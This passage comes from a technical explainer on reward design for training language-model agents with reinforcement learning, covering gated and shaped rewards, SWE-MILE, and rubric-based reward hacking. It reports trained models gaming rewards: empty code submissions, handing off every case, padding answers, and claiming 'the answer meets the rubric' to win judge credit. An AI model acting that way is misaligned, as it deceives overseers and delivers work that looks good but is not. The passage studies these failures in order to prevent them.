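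Sun and colleagues attribute the collapse to three mismatches between the step rewards and the outcome. The step rewards were frequent and easy to earn, while the outcome reward was almost always negative or zero and gave little guidance. The sizes of the two rewards were also mismatched, so the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Finally, the step rewards reflected the designers' ideas about good conduct, which were not directly connected to a working repair.

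G-RA prevented the collapse, but the agent did not get better at solving problems. It solved 0.2 per cent of them before training and at every later checkpoint. On a second benchmark of 50 Linux kernel faults, the submission rate rose from 22 to 86 per cent and the code-change rate from 12 to 42 per cent, but the agent solved none of the faults.

The paper is unclear about an outcome reward exactly at the threshold of 0. Its definition counts this as a pass, but its formula cancels the lower rewards. A change that fails the tests scores exactly 0, so the treatment of ties determines whether nearly every real repair attempt kept its step rewards. The accompanying text suggests they did, because it lists only missing and empty submissions as failures. But a badly formatted turn also scores exactly 0 against a threshold of 0, and there the text matches the formula and cancels the rewards for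 tool use. Anyone implementing the method has to choose a rule for each level.

The researchers also varied the outcome threshold. With a threshold low enough to let every attempt through, submissions and code changes fell to zero after 75 steps. Both measures improved more slowly when only solved problems kept their step rewards than when every submission kept them. So the step rewards helped, at least in teaching the agent to submit. But if failing changes also kept these rewards, the agent still had an incentive to waste time, because it could earn a reward of 6 with 13 idle turns followed by a trivial edit and a submission. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

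### Raising the share of attempts that pass

The simplest remedy for failed groups is to start with a better policy. In a warm-up by imitation, the model learns to reproduce good attempts before reinforcement learning begins. If this raises the chance of passing all gates from 0.05 to 0.2, the share of failed groups drops from 66 to 17 per cent. This requires a set of good attempts to copy, and the model also copies their weaknesses. The warm-up used by Sun and colleagues taught the form of the work but did not make success common. They made eight attempts at each of 457 tasks and kept about 3,000 of the 3,656, but DeepSeek-V3 solved only 16.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified under the same conditions, so the small model probably imitated mostly unsuccessful attempts. The refund agent should imitate only attempts that pass the gates and pay the right amount.

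Another remedy is to introduce the gates in stages. Suppose an untrained agent passes each of three independent gates 37 per cent of the time, so it passes all three in 5 per cent of attempts. If training starts with one gate and adds the next whenever the agent passes the earlier ones 95 per cent of the time, the share of failed groups starts at about 2 per cent and is at most 4 per cent when the last gate is added.

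The drawback is that training rewards violations until their gates are added. Without the gate on the identity check, C has the highest advantage of the four refund attempts, so the agent would first learn the shortcut and then have to unlearn it. It is safer to keep every gate from the start and introduce the tasks in stages instead. The refund agent could begin with small refunds that never need approval, then move on to larger ones. This approach never rewards a violation, but it takes more work because someone has to sort or write the tasks.

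### Using or discarding failed attempts

Partial credit below the gate, such as a floor that falls with each violation, gives failed attempts different rewards, so a group with no compliant attempt can still produce an update.

But that update can reinforce a violation. If seven attempts break both rules and the eighth only skips the identity check, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a perfect refund would get among seven violations. One fix is to set any positive advantage of a gated attempt to zero. The update then still discourages the worst attempts without making any violation more likely, but it no longer encourages attempts that came close.

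Filtering instead drops groups with identical rewards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them with new tasks until the training batch is full. As *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out, this happens only after the agent has finished the attempts, so it doesn't save the compute used to make them. With a pass rate of 0.05 and groups of eight, the agent has to make about 24 attempts for each group that contributes. GRESO, which was tested on mathematics, uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which tasks will give identical results, and skips them. *Selective Rollout* stops unpromising groups partway, which saves more compute in long tasks but requires guessing how they would have ended.

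Filtering also removes the hardest tasks, because every attempt at them fails. An agent trained only on tasks it sometimes gets right may never learn the rest. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes exploration as the central problem when every attempt at a task fails, because there is no success to reinforce, and mentions methods that use known answers to correct failed attempts. For the refund agent, an employee could supply one correct trajectory for each case that keeps failing.

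Step-level gates judge each step instead of the whole attempt. *TRCA* (2026) uses a rubric to score individual steps of long tasks. If all attempts in a group end with the same result, the advantage from the final outcome is zero, and the step scores become the main signal. A step-level gate could lower the score of the step in C that opened the account without also penalizing the courteous message at the end. But the gate must also cancel credit for every later step that depends on the violation, including the refund, which was possible only because of it. Otherwise, high scores on those later steps could compensate for the violation, as high scores on other dimensions can without a gate.

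### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The step rewards of Sun and colleagues changed which behaviour earned the most reward. Potential-based shaping adds step rewards without causing this change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), and it applies to any agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards on the way.

In the classic failure, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres and kept collecting the reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper of the same name, gives a simple numerical example. Each move has a reward of −1, and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and back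 then brings a net reward of 2 − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

The remedy is to give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and to reward only changes in potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma=1$, a forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but the move back now costs an extra 3. The round trip brings −2, exactly what it cost without the bonus.

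Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. If the final term is also the same, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total, so the best policy doesn't change. For tasks that end, the usual way to ensure this is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what can happen otherwise. An agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent picks the ending with a reward of 0.

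Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any addition without this form can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. This matters when a language model scores every step. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that adding bad scores directly to the reward can change the best policy, and recommends using the scores as potentials instead.

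The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward after a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's choice of actions. As Klassen notes, shaping lowers both by $\Phi(s)$ for every policy. So the difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, doesn't change. If every action leads to a reward of zero, shaping that meets the condition cannot make one of them better than the others.

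Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning for algorithms that estimate the value of each state as they go, because it acts like a good first guess at those values. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a proof of this for a simple algorithm that stores its estimates in a table. GRPO keeps no such estimates. It receives one reward per attempt, and all attempts in a group begin in the same state, so if the final potential is zero, the shaping total is the same for every attempt and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. If the final potential is not zero, a bonus for the final state remains, as *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) works out for this setting. This bonus has the same effects as adding another dimension to the weighted sum. With GRPO, potentials are therefore useful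 only if the designer gives separate credit to each step, which usually means giving up part of the guarantee.

### SWE-MILE

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, made this trade in September 2026 for agents that repair software. Their potential has two parts. Navigation measures how many of the files relevant to the repair the agent has found. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has read its contents, and the score is the average over all relevant files. Verification is the share of failing tests that now pass, minus 0.1 if the agent has broken any test that passed before, and minus half the share of such tests that it has broken. The total potential is

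$$\Phi_t=0.05\,\Phi_t^{\text{navigation}}+0.2\,\Phi_t^{\text{verification}},$$

and each step's reward is the change in $\Phi$.

Suppose a task has two relevant files, four failing tests and 100 passing ones. Reading one of the files earns 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and reading it again earns nothing. An edit that fixes two tests but breaks ten raises the verification score to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35, which earns 0.07. Repairing the ten broken tests earns another 0.03, but this only restores the reward lost by breaking them, so an agent gains nothing overall by breaking tests and then repairing them.

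Each step also receives a fifth of the discounted rewards of later steps, because a correct edit often depends on an earlier search. A badly formatted step loses 0.25. The method then adds this credit to the outcome advantage, which is the attempt's final result (1 or 0) minus the average result of the other attempts in the group.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 tasks, with 16 attempts per task and up to 200 turns per attempt, and evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified.

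| Training | Problems solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 |
| G-RA | 57.9% | 107.4 |
| SWE-MILE without either potential | 59.4% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE without verification | 60.7% | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE without navigation | 62.0% | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 |

The full method also came first on the harder SWE-bench Pro, with 39.3 per cent, compared with 33.9 for GRPO. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, which makes all of them slightly optimistic. The table also contains an independent test of G-RA. On a model that already solves half of the problems, gated rewards for well-formed steps made no difference. (Cui and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description, and they replaced its way of computing advantages with their own.)

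SWE-MILE filters out groups in which every attempt fails before computing any advantage, so the step credit can't help with them. It gives hard tasks a second try and returns them to the pool, where a later policy may do better. The gains therefore come from groups with mixed results, where the credit helps separate useful steps from wasted ones.

Cui and colleagues say that work by Ng and colleagues inspired their method, but they don't claim the same guarantee, and their method differs in several ways. The final potential is not zero, so a failed attempt keeps its credit for two repaired tests. The backward credit and the format penalty are not changes in potential. When the task is to write a whole repository from a specification, the method counts passing tests and limits each step's change to between −6 and +3. An agent that breaks ten tests in one step and repairs them in four gets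 −6 and then +10, for a total of +4 instead of zero. The step that breaks the tests still receives negative credit, which makes it hard for the agent to learn to break tests in order to repair them.

The verification potential also requires a test run after every code change. SWE-MILE runs the tests in a copy of the environment while the agent continues, so testing added only about two seconds to an average repair. Testing took longer when the agent wrote whole repositories. Each attempt required about 27 test runs of roughly five minutes each, though many ran in parallel.

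The refund agent would not need test runs, because its tool log already shows progress. Its potential could rise by 0.1 each for verifying the customer's identity, finding the order and checking for earlier refunds, with each counted only once. Opening the order without verifying identity should add nothing, because the gate forbids it.

### Agents that do nothing

Because most gates are prohibitions, an agent can pass them by refusing, handing the case to a colleague or stopping early. For an agent that fails most of its attempts, doing so often earns the most reward. Suppose a serious attempt at a refund earns 0.8 if it passes the gates and zero otherwise, while an immediate hand-off always earns 0.4. Trying earns more on average only if the agent passes the gates more than half the time. At a pass rate of 0.05, trying earns 0.04 on average, a tenth of the reward for handing off.

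Under GRPO, the agent quickly learns to hand off cases. If one attempt in a group of eight is a hand-off and the other seven break a rule, the hand-off gets the full advantage of +2.65. Once the habit is established, training can hardly undo it. If the agent hands off 95 per cent of its cases, 66 per cent of groups contain only hand-offs, all with about the same reward. These groups no longer score zero, but they provide as little training signal as the all-zero groups did.

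The agents that Sun and colleagues trained with G-RA learned to submit more often, but mostly without changing any code. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of submissions that contained no change rose from about 59 per cent at the start to 76 per cent after 75 steps. These empty submissions accounted for most of the rise in completion from 47.6 to 93.8 per cent. An empty submission scored −1, compared with −2 for no submission, and the agent could make one without understanding the problem.

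One remedy is to give no credit for rules that never came into play. The immediate hand-off D got 0.2 for procedure and 0.1 for economy, though it had barely begun. If those two dimensions count only once the agent has opened the order, D keeps only the 0.1 for its message, and attempting the task has a higher expected reward than handing off once the pass rate exceeds 12.5 per cent, instead of 50. Setting the final potential to zero similarly discourages early stopping. Otherwise, an agent could verify the customer's identity, collect 0.1 for progress and end the conversation.

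Gating the required actions, as Bank-World does, removes all reward for inaction. But it also lowers the share of attempts that pass, which brings back the failed groups. Handing off is also sometimes right, for instance when the records contradict each other.

The reward for a hand-off should therefore depend on whether the case needed a human. The shop can label its training cases in advance, then count a hand-off as correct where a colleague had to decide and score it close to zero where the agent could have paid the refund itself. The training set needs enough cases of both kinds, because if nearly all of them need a hand-off, an agent that never opens an order will still score well.

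## How agents score well and miss the goal

An agent that hands off every case gets a high reward without doing what the shop wants. A reward can fail this way for three reasons. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the attempt doesn't meet. The rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect judge rewards poor work. Or the judge and the criteria may both be sound, but adding up the scores lets many small successes outweigh one serious failure.

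The refund agent can show all three problems. A judge may accept "you will have your money soon" as a clear statement of when the money will arrive. The rubric has no criterion for how many questions the agent asks the customer. Without a gate, high scores for message and economy outweigh the skipped identity check. Each problem needs a different remedy, because a better judge can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric, and adding a criterion doesn't help if the agent can make up for failing it with high scores on others.

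### A definition of reward hacking

All three are routes to reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Here the proxy is the rubric score and the true reward is what the shop wants. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average rewards of policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

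$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes the work worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are equally valuable and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, no change of plan can raise the proxy and lower the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. Wrong weights can have the same effect. Suppose the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy counts each room as 1. The robot then prefers the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, to the kitchen, worth 3.

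Very few proxies are safe by this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. Suppose the shop values the message at 0.05, but the rubric gives it a weight of 0.2. If the agent switches to a policy that scores 0.1 lower on the outcome and 0.5 higher on the message, its reward rises by 0.05 while its value to the shop falls by 0.025.

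Almost every rubric is hackable in principle, so experiments need a threshold for when hacking has happened. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's level. In one example, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed of traffic block the motorway's on-ramps, so cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps stop completely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The base-policy definition suits rubric training because the model from before reinforcement learning is always available for comparison.

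### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate judge errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B for another. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training.

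Before training, the researchers compared several possible judges with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers. The table gives errors as a percentage of all criteria judged:

| Judge | Medicine: undeserved credit | Medicine: missed credit | Science: undeserved credit | Science: missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
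| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

These rates understate the problem, because training favours the answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues measure this with an exploitation rate. They take the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculate the share of this credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. In medical runs with the weak judge, the rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

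The weak judge also led to worse results on the medical test HealthBench. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200 and then fell to 27.7 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 31.6 per cent.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by type of error. In 36.0 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. In the remaining 29.4 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Because judges sometimes credit answers that meet only part of a criterion, the refund rubric should split "states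 the amount and the arrival date" into two criteria. Code can then combine the two results if the shop wants both.

The panel can be wrong too. When the researchers compared all the judges with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less often, so the difference between the two judges is more reliable than the exact rates.

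Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although judging by the training reward, training should have continued.

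A policy can also influence the judge directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to claim their answers were correct or met the rubric, and a judge that scored such answers highly. The researchers regraded flagged responses with instructions not to reward these claims alone, and removed credit if the judge's supporting quotation was missing or only a heading. The average score, originally 0.83, then fell. At one late checkpoint, all eight attempts received full credit in 41.2 per cent of groups, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between those attempts. For an agent, the equivalent claim is "I have verified your identity". A check of the tool log does not depend on such a claim, but a judge that reads only the final message may give credit for it.

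### When the rubric is incomplete

The stronger judge largely fixed the scoring errors, but the answers still got worse. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's in two ways. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

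| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the weight is on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and 8.6 per cent is on criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent on the presence criteria and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent on the absence criteria. The pass rate rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, followed by mentions of a topic, from 35.0 to 58.4 per cent. It fell from 59.4 to 53.0 per cent for criteria that prohibit something specific, such as inventing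 eligibility rules.

The losses had little effect on the reward. After weighting, the criteria about what to include added about 13.4 points to the average score, and those about what to avoid subtracted less than 0.2. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contain more claims, and the number of false claims also rose.

In the comparison without rubrics, however, the judges still had to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench rubrics put 22.5 per cent of their weight on errors and unwanted content, which may be why the rating fell less, but the difference could have other causes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained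 one model per setting and describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

Even so, the refund rubric has a similar imbalance. Its message criteria reward stating the amount, date and reason, but nothing lowers the score for a false promise, an irrelevant paragraph or a request for information the agent already has. The agent can therefore raise its score by writing more.

### When adding the scores hides a failure

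*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds the same reversal and attributes it to adding the scores together. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO for 300 steps. Each rubric had about 30 criteria, and the ordinary reward was their weighted sum. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

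Training on the sum raised coverage from the untrained model's 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. About 20 points of that drop came in the first 50 steps. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

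Agents can score well and miss the goal because points for easy criteria can compensate for failures on important ones. For example, a rubric may give equal weight to a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water. The model can already write the reminder before training, so the quickest way to raise its reward is to meet more of the easy criteria.

Before training, the researchers tested this incentive on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. They made one kind of change to the answers at a time and measured its effect on three rewards: the plain sum, the same criteria in groups, and their full method, ProRubric. The table gives the average change in points out of 100.

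| Edit | Sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases show that changes of about one point mean little. Under the summed reward, naming an item raises the score far more than deleting the key advice lowers it, so an answer can drop its most important sentence, mention one more condition and still score higher. Grouping the criteria removes the gain from naming an item, but none of the rewards penalises the missing advice by much, which suggests that grouping will solve only part of the problem.

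A designer can test the refund agent's reward in an afternoon by scoring 50 logged trajectories, then scoring them again after an edit such as adding a polite but empty sentence to the message, deleting the arrival date, or inserting a needless lookup. If an edit that makes the work worse raises the average reward, the agent will probably learn that behavior during training.

**Conjunctive groups.** A conjunctive group is a set of criteria that earn credit only when all of them hold. ProRubric sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency, planning the tests and advising the patient what to do next. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\tilde w_k$ of group $k$ is the total weight of its criteria, and the reward is

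$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in the group. In the full method, a language model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

To see how grouping changes the incentive, suppose the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The increase in expected reward per unit increase in $p_i$ is

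$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\ \text{ for the sum},\qquad \frac{\tilde w_k}{\sum_\ell \tilde w_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\neq i}p_j\ \text{ for conjunctive groups}.$$

In a conjunctive group, which gives reward only when every criterion is met, the value of meeting one criterion depends on how often the policy meets the others. Suppose the refund agent's message group has a weight of 0.2 and three equally weighted criteria. The agent states the amount in 90 per cent of messages, the arrival date in 90 per cent and the reason in 30 per cent. If the group is a sum, expected reward rises with the probability of meeting a criterion at a rate of 0.067 for each one. If the group is conjunctive, the rate is 0.054 for the amount and the date but 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 for the reason, so the agent gains most by improving the part it most often omits. If it meets each criterion only 10 per cent of the time,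 however, the rate falls to 0.002, and the agent has almost no incentive to improve on any of them.

**What changed after training.** The researchers trained three models with each reward. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
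| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Implicit aggregation (one score for the whole list) | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Implicit aggregation recovered 10.7 points, which is consistent with the advantage Gunjal and colleagues found for it. Both also produced higher coverage than the sum did.

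The row with new weights shows that reweighting the criteria did not improve appropriateness. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5 per cent of the list. They gave formatting and duplicate criteria a weight of zero, and criteria that called for needless tests a weight of −1. If the original weights were equal, the critical criteria would now have about 38 per cent of the positive weight, so most of the reward was still available from other criteria. The trained model also often included the key decision but buried it, and a higher weight for mentioning the decision doesn't discourage that.

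Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness either. Halving the response limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. A strong penalty for departing from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4 because the model had learned little. Training the model to imitate good answers to questions from the same collection, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data was not the problem.

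The researchers also trained models on science, general dialogue and writing. To compare the subjects, a judge scored 200 answers in each on four general qualities: whether the answer addresses the main request first, suits the user, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates established claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how two edits changed the sum before training.

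| Subject | Change after training on the sum | Change after ProRubric | Edit: name an item | Edit: add unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The science criteria require derivations, so an answer earns no credit for only naming an item. But adding correct material that nobody requested still raises the score, and the answers become less focused. Writing tasks have the same incentive, yet the answers improved, and the researchers have no firm explanation. The edit test therefore shows what a reward encourages, but not whether the answers will be better or worse overall. Regrouping the science criteria without rewriting them helped little.

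### How far the ProRubric result goes

No version of the reward restored appropriateness to 54.1 while still letting the model learn much. One reason is that the reward still adds the groups together, so a longer answer can satisfy more of them. In a small comparison of 35 medical answers, appending substantial new material raised the ordinary sum by 41.4 points and the ProRubric score by 48.8. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

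Giving each group of criteria partial credit on a four-level scale did about as well as requiring every criterion to hold, so the results also don't show that a group has to be all-or-nothing. Merging all the criteria into a single group did as well on appropriateness, although in about two thirds of the sets of attempts, every attempt then got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from them. In all these versions, the judge no longer scores each small criterion separately. For an agent that rarely completes a group, partial credit is better because it preserves more of the differences between attempts.

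The size of the loss depends on the judge. All the training scores came from ByteDance's Doubao-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did most of the evaluation. After training on the sum, appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek was the judge, but by only 8.2 when the judge was a second model from the Doubao family. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna also rated the sum worst, but rated the plain regrouping slightly above full ProRubric. In blind comparisons without a rubric, both DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the medical sum. In science, DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of clear decisions, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3 per cent. The evidence that training made the answers worse is therefore much stronger for medicine than for science.

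Conjunctive groups don't replace gates. Suppose each of the refund agent's four dimensions counts only if the attempt meets all its criteria. A then scores 0.7 because it loses all credit for message and economy, while C, which skipped the identity check, loses all credit for procedure but still scores 0.8. Moving the identity check into the same group as the correct refund puts A ahead, because C loses that group's weight of 0.6 and drops to 0.4 while A stays at 0.7. This is better, but an attempt that opens a stranger's account should earn less than 0.4.

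A conjunctive group also requires a reliable judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, the most common error was passing a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one. A judge that gives a whole group one verdict can make the same error, so it is safer to have the judge score each part separately and combine the results in code.

### Two explanations for the same reversal

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criterion scores. An experiment in the second paper helps compare these explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which requires the answer to respond to the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave it between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The results for appropriateness were as follows.

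| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to a plain sum gained 8.2 points, and regrouping the old criteria with ProRubric gained 10.8. Doing both gained 17.1, nearly the total of the separate gains. This suggests that the incomplete rubric and the plain sum each caused part of the loss. Similarly, clearer criteria alone produced about half of the improvement that Lv and colleagues found. However, the added criterion has an unfair advantage because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure the result.

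The success of implicit aggregation supports both explanations. A judge that reads the whole list and gives one score can stop minor criteria from outweighing a serious fault, but it can also apply standards that the rubric doesn't contain. In the edit test, a needless medical test that no criterion prohibited lowered the implicit score by 4.5 points but hardly changed the sum. Some of the apparent improvement in aggregation may therefore come from the judge filling gaps in the rubric.

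Compensation also helps explain Mahmoud and colleagues' results. Their rubrics prohibited some faults, but the trained model committed those faults more often because it could gain far more points on other criteria in the summed reward. Compensation can't explain why the answers became much less concise, though, if hardly any criterion required conciseness. Judge errors played a part in both studies. In the ProRubric experiments, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed some of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek failed. These made up 27.5 per cent of the physicians' criteria before training on the summed reward and about 45 per cent after it.

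### Agents that work in many steps

These experiments all used single answers. The closest parallel for an agent comes from Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book about training runs on one or a few GPUs. Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching, using the sum of five components as the reward. The reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy was to gate the reward on a correct answer. But training on accuracy alone also collapsed in a setting where training on the multi-part reward survived, and without rewards for behaviour the agent made far too many tool calls. This one practitioner's account shows that the failure happens, but not how often.

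Sun and colleagues trained software agents on a plain sum of step and outcome rewards, and the agents collapsed. This is better-controlled evidence, because gating the same components prevented the collapse. Compensation between reward components therefore affects agents too, and may affect them more, since an agent can repeat an easy step many times.

Rewarding only the final result can also change an agent's procedure. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares two methods for training a 1.5-billion-parameter tool-using model. Both improved accuracy during training, but the model trained with ReTool increasingly answered without tools. The model trained with the other method, which assigns credit differently, kept using tools and did better on held-out tasks. A refund agent could similarly learn to guess amounts instead of looking them up if most training cases had the same price.

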